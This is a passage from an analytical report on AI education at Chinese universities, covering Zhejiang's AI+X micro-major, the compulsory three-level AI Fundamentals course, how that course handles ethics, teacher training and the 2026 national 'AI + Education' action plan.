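The foundation now includes a one-credit course in the mathematics of AI. Students choose three of eight core courses, including Nanjing's on large models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and Fudan's on embodied intelligence. They also choose two of seven practical courses, all taught by companies. Baidu teaches students to work with large models, and the chip maker MetaX teaches them to build agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps). Huawei and Baidu were also involved in 2021. SenseTime, Intel and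 Dell have since left, and Alibaba, the games company NetEase and the chip makers Biren and NVIDIA have joined.

Cross-subject courses now make up three of 15 credits (20 per cent), up from one of 12 (8 per cent). There are also many more of them. Zhejiang's own list has 50, partly because it has been planning at least 100 courses that combine AI with other disciplines, according to Peking University's *Zhejiang University's General AI Curriculum*. Eight come from the agriculture college, including one on running a smart tea plantation. None comes from the law school, so a law student would have been worse off in this respect in 2025 than in 2021. Zhejiang says the list is still growing, and students at the other four universities may have different choices.

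Ethics gained the most from the redesign. In 2021 it was one of the ten cross-subject electives, taught by Chen Xiaoping of USTC and Pan Enrong of Zhejiang. That autumn, Wu and his co-authors wrote that ethics was "an important part" of core AI courses in general, although their own program did not require it. Since 2025 every student has had to take one of two one-credit courses, Zhejiang's *AI Ethics and Safety* or Nanjing's *AI Applications and Their Ethical Dimensions*.

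The ethics course carries one of the micro-major's 15 credits, or about 7 per cent, slightly more than the 5 per cent given to ethics in Wu's "Introduction to AI". How much of the course concerns ethics in the ordinary sense depends on the teacher. Zhejiang's course has the same title as the ethics module in "Introduction to AI", where two of the three topics are largely technical. Students who want more can take the philosophy school's courses on the ethics of technology and the philosophy of AI as cross-subject electives.

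Wu's part in these changes is unclear. Neither the announcement nor the new rules mention him, though one of the two introductory courses has the same title as the course he leads in the 101 Plan.

### Applicants, certificates and the student survey

More than 2,000 students applied for the first 300 places, so there was clear demand for AI teaching outside computer science.

In April 2022, 66 students, 22 per cent of the first intake, received certificates. The intake had up to two years to finish and was only one year in, so this is not a final completion rate. The final rate may never have been published. In May 2023, just after the two years ended, Chen mentioned only the April 2022 certificates, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the figure of 66 in 2024. They were probably using the old number, though it is possible that almost nobody finished in the second year. The universities do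 not appear to have published any enrolment or certificate totals since April 2022, even when they relaunched the program.

Zhang and colleagues' case study, presented to the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE), is the most detailed account of how the program worked. They interviewed five of the program's teachers, three of whom had also helped design it, and collected ten documents from internal and public sources. They sorted their findings under three headings from earlier research on interdisciplinary teaching: the program's aims, its teaching, and the support behind it.

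The study is useful for describing the program but weak as an evaluation. All four authors worked at Zhejiang University and belonged to the state-funded project behind Zhihai. They chose the program partly because they considered it successful, and they interviewed no students. Several other project members had taken part in the micro-major.

According to survey results reported by Zhang and colleagues, more than 84 per cent of the first graduates were going on to further study, and more than half were to study something related to AI. Among those surveyed about their motives, 94 per cent had joined to prepare for interdisciplinary research, 40 per cent mentioned further study and 20 per cent better job prospects. They do not say how many students answered. If the 84 per cent refers to all 66 graduates, it means about 56 people.

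These numbers probably reflect the students more than the program. The universities are among China's best, many of their students go on to graduate school anyway, and those who finished the program had applied to do extra work. A comparison with the unsuccessful applicants would have been more informative, and with 1,700 of them it should have been possible.

### Criticism of the AI+X approach

Zhang and colleagues see a weakness in the program's content, which they describe as "not interdisciplinary, but purely the knowledge and skills of AI". Students learn AI separately from their own subject and have to combine the two themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this design "embedded" and consider it sensible. But some students asked for more interdisciplinary projects, which suggests they found combining the subjects difficult.

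Other programs do more to connect AI to specific fields. East China Normal University has its own AI+X micro-major of 10 to 14 credits, in which students take two or three basic AI courses and then usually two or three more in a particular field. Zhejiang University and the China Academy of Art run a 15-credit micro-major in intelligent art and design, with courses on subjects such as how people and machines can create work together. But a program like that serves one field, and general AI courses with some choice at the end are much cheaper to provide than the dozens of such programs the universities would need to reach everyone the AI+X micro-major admits.

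The founders knew about this problem by 2021, when Wu and his co-authors wrote that one of the program's challenges was turning interdisciplinary research into projects suitable for students from outside AI. The extra cross-subject credits in 2025 partly address it, but such credits still make up only a fifth of the program.

Zhou Zhihua's defence of core AI research is also a broader objection to the emphasis on AI+X. According to the Jiangsu association's digest of his 2026 talk, he said that without advances in the core, applications only put old wine in new bottles. He illustrated the point with the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, part of which went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Zhou described Hassabis as an "AI" person, who solves problems that others have defined, and Jumper as "AI+X", because he built knowledge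 of chemistry into the system. Chemists who use such tools in their own research are "X+AI".

The micro-major mostly trains people of Zhou's "X+AI" type. It doesn't admit AI students, so it doesn't divert anyone from training for core AI research. It could still harm that research by drawing away teachers and money, but the program is small and several universities share the teaching. Zhou's university, Nanjing, helps run it, and two Nanjing teachers, Yu Yang and Li Ming, taught its 2021 course on reinforcement learning.

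Zhou also made a good argument for teaching AI to students of other subjects. He said AI tools help humanities students more than scientists, because humanities students often have ideas they lack the technical skill to carry out. In an entrepreneurship class at Nanjing, humanities students often came up with the ideas and worked out what users needed. Some of his other evidence is weaker. According to the digest, he said people make fundamental advances in AI between the ages of 59 and 73, and applied breakthroughs between 30 and 35. Jumper fits the second range, but Hassabis, Zhou's own example of a pure AI researcher, was in his mid-forties when AlphaFold 2 appeared.

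Wu and Zhou disagree most about what AI is. Wu and his co-authors say that it is interdisciplinary by nature and that its next advances will come partly from other subjects. Zhou applies that description only to intelligence science, and says that AI rests mainly on computer science, mathematics and engineering. AlphaFold 2 partly supports both views, since it needed chemistry as well as advances in machine learning. The micro-major can be useful even if Wu is wrong about this, because a pharmacist can benefit from learning AI whether or not pharmacy contributes to AI research.

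## Teacher training and AI courses for every student

Chinese universities opened AI majors faster than they could find people to teach them, as Wang warned in 2021. Offering an AI course to every student makes the shortage worse, because it needs far more teachers than a computer science school can supply. In August 2026 Wei reported that teachers had become one of the main limits on reform. Many still relied on fixed lectures and knew little about other subjects or what industry needed. Wu has worked on training current AI teachers and preparing teachers of other subjects to teach AI.

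### Training teachers at other universities

The 101 Plan has a group of classroom observers for each course, including Wu's. Besides observing classes, they study past results and students' practical work, and discuss their findings with the teachers. The universities take turns hosting the workshops, according to Chen, and teams of experts train both the observers and the teachers. The planners promised "measurable" improvement, but Chen gave no measurements for the AI course in 2023.

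A second route is the virtual teaching office. In a Chinese university, a teaching office (教研室) traditionally brings together teachers of the same subject in one department to agree on its content and prepare lessons. A virtual office does the same for teachers at different universities. The AI office, which specialises in AI+X, opened on 23 April 2022. It starts from the topics in Wu's "Introduction to AI" and combines textbooks, shared courses and a practice platform. A small university with two AI lecturers could therefore use material that a team of 40 had worked on. Chen did not say how many teachers had joined.

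Wu had set numerical targets the year before. In his 2021 teaching-award file, which Zhejiang University published, he proposed to do the following within three years:

- hold three AI+X training sessions for teachers each year
- hold at least ten forums on AI
- reach 800 universities in central and western China, 5,000 teachers and more than a million students

Nine sessions for 5,000 teachers would average about 550 people each, which suggests lectures more than supervised practice. China had only 1,258 undergraduate institutions in 2020, so a count of 800 in the centre and west alone would probably have to include vocational colleges. The file's verb, 辐射覆盖 (roughly "radiate out and cover"), is also vague, so the count could include universities where only one lecturer downloaded slides.

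The number of these people the training reached is unknown. Chen reported no totals in May 2023, about halfway through the three years, and later accounts of Wu's work do not mention the targets. There is better evidence of what happened at Wu's own university.

### A compulsory course at Zhejiang

In December 2019 Yuan Luotian, a second-year chemistry student, wrote to Wu, a stranger to him, to ask how he could learn to use AI to develop drugs. Zhejiang University had no general AI course at the time, and students outside computing had to find their own way into the computing school's classes. Wu put him in touch with a doctoral student. Two and a half years later Yuan asked to do a doctorate under Wu. Wu at first refused because he had one place a year and gave it to people with a computing background, but he changed his mind when Yuan showed him his research and his record on the AI+X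 micro-major. Ji Yuya's *人人学AI，怎么教才对* (2025), a report in the provincial newspaper *Zhejiang Daily*, presents the episode as one of the things that led to a course for everyone. At least a dozen colleges had also called Wu to ask for computing teachers. The calls stopped once pilot classes began in 2024.

The university founded a centre for AI teaching in March 2024 and published a "red book" on students' AI literacy the same year. It then made a course called "AI Fundamentals" (人工智能基础) compulsory, starting with the undergraduates who entered in 2024. (The English description of the curriculum on Peking University's site calls it "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence", but it is separate from Wu's 101 Plan course.) It has three levels:

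| Level | Students | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| A | Science, engineering, agriculture, medicine | Building AI applications for problems in their field |
| B | Social sciences, with some programming | Principles of AI and its uses in their subjects |
| C | Humanities and arts, without programming | Basic knowledge, interest in the subject, ethics and social responsibility |

Students can choose a harder level than the one for their subject. Xiang Ruotong, who was studying Japanese, moved from level C to level B because he wanted a course that included coding.

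Level A is fairly demanding for a general course. According to Zhejiang's syllabus, it takes 32 class hours over 16 weeks, and students are expected to know some Python or C already. They spend eight hours on the basics, six on machine learning, ten on deep learning and eight on language processing and large language models. The seven practical exercises include training a program to recognise images, trying to predict share prices and adapting a DeepSeek model into a personal assistant. Students finish with a group project in their own field. Large language models were missing from the 2023 outline of "Introduction to AI" but are now a substantial part of what a first-year agriculture student learns.

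Humanities students take a gentler course, level C. Mao Ruohan, who teaches it, has degrees in archaeology and museum studies and had to learn the textbook before teaching it. He spent five or six hours preparing each 90-minute class. His students were most interested in using AI for museum tours. Mao tells them that his mathematics is about as good as theirs, so if he could learn AI, they can too.

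In spring 2025 nearly 3,000 students took the course in 58 classes. Only a few of its 67 teachers came from the computing school. The rest, like Mao, came from other colleges among the 29 involved. They all used the same textbooks, slides and practical exercises, and Xu Duanqing, the computer scientist in charge of level C, treated Mao as the test of whether these materials were ready. Qi Yu, a brain researcher who wrote the hardest chapters of the level B book, asked social science students to circle whatever they could not follow in a draft, and they circled a good deal of it. Zhuang Shulin, an environmental scientist, explained deep neural networks by comparing the stages of machine learning to buying and cooking food.

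This partly solves the shortage, and a museum specialist may be better than a programmer at showing a history student what AI is for. But a teacher who has only just learned the material may be unable to answer a hard question or notice a mistake in the slides. Hangzhou Net's *让AI回到“人”的尺度* (2026) reports that teachers from 28 departments had completed special training by October 2026, but does not describe the training's length or content.

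### How the course handles ethics

Level A students study ethics mainly in the second week. The class covers AI fakery, moral dilemmas, conflicts between values, survivorship bias (drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible) and how to respond to such problems. In the same two class hours, the teacher also has to demonstrate some applications, present government policy on AI ethics and explain the group project. Even if the whole session were spent on ethics, it would be about 6 per cent of the course, close to the share in "Introduction to AI" and the micro-major. AI fakery comes up again briefly in week 13.

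The course designers list privacy, biased algorithms and explainability among the aims, but they group them under "ideological and political" goals, along with China's strengths and weaknesses in AI and its national strategy. Teachers discuss foreign restrictions on chips in week 3 and encourage students to support Chinese models in week 4. A teacher could therefore easily spend the time meant for ethics on industrial policy.

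Testing is weaker than teaching here. The final written examination counts for 40 per cent of the mark, and the rest comes from:

- practical work, 25 per cent
- periodic tests, 20 per cent
- written exercises, 10 per cent
- attendance and taking part in quizzes and surveys, 5 per cent

The syllabus reserves no part of the mark for ethics. It expects students to show their understanding of ethics in discussions and reports, and to consider social responsibility in their projects. The examination may include questions on ethics, but none of the seven practical exercises is about it. The syllabus's example of a group project is a face-reading program, and a student who built a good one could probably get a high mark without considering whether it should be used.

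Level C may do better, since ethics is one of its stated purposes. The division is still odd, because the students most likely to build AI systems are in level A.

### The provincial rollout

In autumn 2025, Zhejiang province extended general AI courses to all first-year undergraduates. eHangzhou's *Zhejiang expands AI courses to all university freshmen* reports 25 provincial courses, which Zhejiang University and other leading universities developed with AI companies, and more than 100 courses that 66 universities had made for their own students. Lan Dengjun, head of the provincial education department's higher education division, said the range of levels let teachers adapt to what students already knew.

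So much freedom means that many kinds of course can count as "an AI course". Shaoxing University's general AI course, for example, is *Python Programming*. Programming is useful preparation for AI, but a student could learn it without learning how a language model works or why it produces false information.

On 28 August 2025, just before term, Zhejiang's education department issued trial AI literacy standards for schoolteachers and university teachers in *浙江省高等学校教师人工智能素养框架（试行）* (2025) and a companion document. Wu publicly supported the rollout, and his university supplied some of the courses. There is no evidence that he designed the provincial policy.

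### Wu's case for teaching everyone

Wu's argument is mostly practical. "Mastering the use of AI is now a skill that everyone should acquire," he told Xinhua in *China Focus* (2025), because AI had become a general technology for study, research and work. He told Ji that June that universities should teach what society needs, and that students should not be left with no way to learn AI while everyone outside was talking about it. He said teaching in the provincial courses should follow demand and reach all students through different levels.

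He also wants students to make things. In May 2026 he described Zhejiang's new Future Learning Center, a building for student projects, as a path where students find an interest, build skills and then develop an invention (Zhejiang University, 2026). Students there have built a fruit-picking robot and a light racing car. Wu sees the general course as an introduction to such work. By October 2026 the university had 220 courses combining AI with other subjects for students who wanted to go further.

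His remarks on ethics are much less specific. In October 2026 he said that without AI "we would struggle to take a step" (我们将举步维艰), and called on young people to defend the "bottom line of civilisation" (文明底线) and cultivate a humanistic spirit. Hangzhou Net connects this appeal with the arrival of embodied AI and with Wu's interest in ethical rules and values. He seems to mean that people should keep their own moral standards as machines become more capable, and should decide what the machines are for, but he did not say which standards were in danger or what threatened them.

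Wu also did not mention military use, serious accidents or AI systems that people can no longer control in any of these statements from 2025 and 2026, and he did not dwell on misuse or over-reliance. Newspapers print only a sentence or two from an interview, so he may well have said more. But his general introduction to AI, *走进人工智能*, has a similar balance. Its motto includes "keep to its rules", and its four themes are the history of AI, its techniques, research across subjects and the training of innovators. The level A syllabus is more concrete than Wu's public remarks because it includes privacy and bias, but it does not cover loss of control either.

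His university helped draft a reference framework on the ethics of AI in education for the World Digital Education Conference in Hangzhou in May 2026. The university's account quotes Wu on the Future Learning Center but does not connect him with the framework.

### The 2026 "AI + Education" action plan

China's central government adopted the idea of an AI course for every student in April 2026, when the Ministry of Education issued the "AI + Education" Action Plan with the National Development and Reform Commission, the industry and science ministries, and the National Data Administration. The plan is dated 2 April, exactly eight years after the 2018 action plan.

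Under the new plan, AI should become a "public foundational course" in higher education, a type of course students take whatever their major. Universities are also to have AI teaching materials for different disciplines and majors. The plan's wording is softer than some reports suggest. It says "efforts shall be made" to create the course and all students "shall be encouraged" to master AI. The five bodies set no number of hours or credits, and the only deadline is 2030, by which AI education should cover every stage of schooling.

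The provisions for teachers are firmer. The government is to write national standards for teachers' AI literacy, train all teachers according to their jobs, and add AI to teacher qualification exams. Schools are also encouraged to test teachers' competence on a large scale, which would produce the sort of results that Wu's 2021 targets lacked.

The five bodies address ethics, which was absent from the 2018 plan. They call for more research on AI ethics and want the state's educational models to be secure and ethical. They also aim to prevent forgery, academic misconduct, leaks of private information and a worse examination "rat race". But they do not require the university course to cover ethics. Their plans for schools to keep digital records on students and use AI to analyse how teachers behave in class raise further ethical questions.

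Wu has no documented role in this plan. It lists no drafters, and his term in the ministry's Expert Group had ended more than five years earlier. Parts of the plan resemble his work, including its support for micro-majors and its phrase for training by level and type (分层分类), which Zhejiang also uses for its courses. But the phrase is common in Chinese education policy, and the ministry could have drawn on similar programmes at other universities. Beihang University and Xinjiang University, for example, both made an introductory AI course compulsory in spring 2025, with different versions for arts and science students.

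### Doubts about compulsory courses

Some of the criticism is about students' time. China Daily's *AI redefining talent, university infrastructure* (2026) reports that Tan Jianrong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a forum that students have limited "bandwidth" and that universities should teach them how to acquire knowledge instead of handing over more of it. According to Zou, Fang Fuquan, who fears for the basic sciences, told *Beijing News* that people may lack the knowledge to notice that an AI-generated video breaks the laws of physics. An AI course would not give them that knowledge. However, two credits are a small part of a degree, and level A students apply AI to their own subject.

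Deciding what the course should teach is harder, now that students already use AI. People's Daily Online's *当AI成为“标配”，大学该教什么* (2026) cites a survey of 1,953 undergraduates at more than 400 universities, in which 99 per cent used AI tools and over 60 per cent were unsure what counted as reasonable use. Fewer than 30 per cent said their university offered systematic AI courses. The article also reports that several university presidents warned new students that September against handing their thinking over to AI. It proposes marking how students ask questions, find evidence and revise, as well as the finished work.

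The survey supports Wu's view that universities should teach AI to everyone, but weakens his usual reason for it. If nearly every student already uses AI, most of them need to learn when an answer is wrong and which work they must do themselves, more than how to use it. Tsinghua's computer science department made "cognitive autonomy" (认知自治) the main goal of general AI education in a report that September, as AI光影社's *清华AIGE红皮书解读（8）* (2026) explains. This goal is closer to the presidents' worry than anything in Wu's published remarks.

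Zhou Zhihua told university teachers in 2026 that a general course should first distinguish powerful AI from "strong AI", by which he means a machine with its own consciousness, according to the Jiangsu association's digest. Large models beat people at many tasks, he said, but they are statistical models trained on huge amounts of data, and greater ability does not bring them closer to consciousness. This distinction is useful for students who think a chatbot has feelings, but it could also mislead them, because an AI system doesn't need to be conscious to do serious harm.

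Clear evidence shows that students want the course. Zhejiang's course team surveyed 901 first-years in late 2024 and found that about 95 per cent thought it necessary to learn about AI, while 86 per cent had not studied it before. Wu's school textbook had been used across the province for years, but in elective lessons that had evidently not reached most of these students. Ji also describes full classrooms at eight in the morning and third-year accounting students sitting in on a level A class in the medical school.

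There is much less evidence about what students learn. Fudan, which offers a wide choice of AI courses, reports more than 110 courses and 17,000 enrolments since 2024, according to Luan Xiaona's *从普及到应用，复旦大学这样打造AI大课* (2026). Zhejiang also reports enrolments, but it could find out more fairly easily because its classes at each level sit the same final exam. The university could compare the results of students taught by computer scientists with those of students whose teachers, like Mao, had only just learned the subject.
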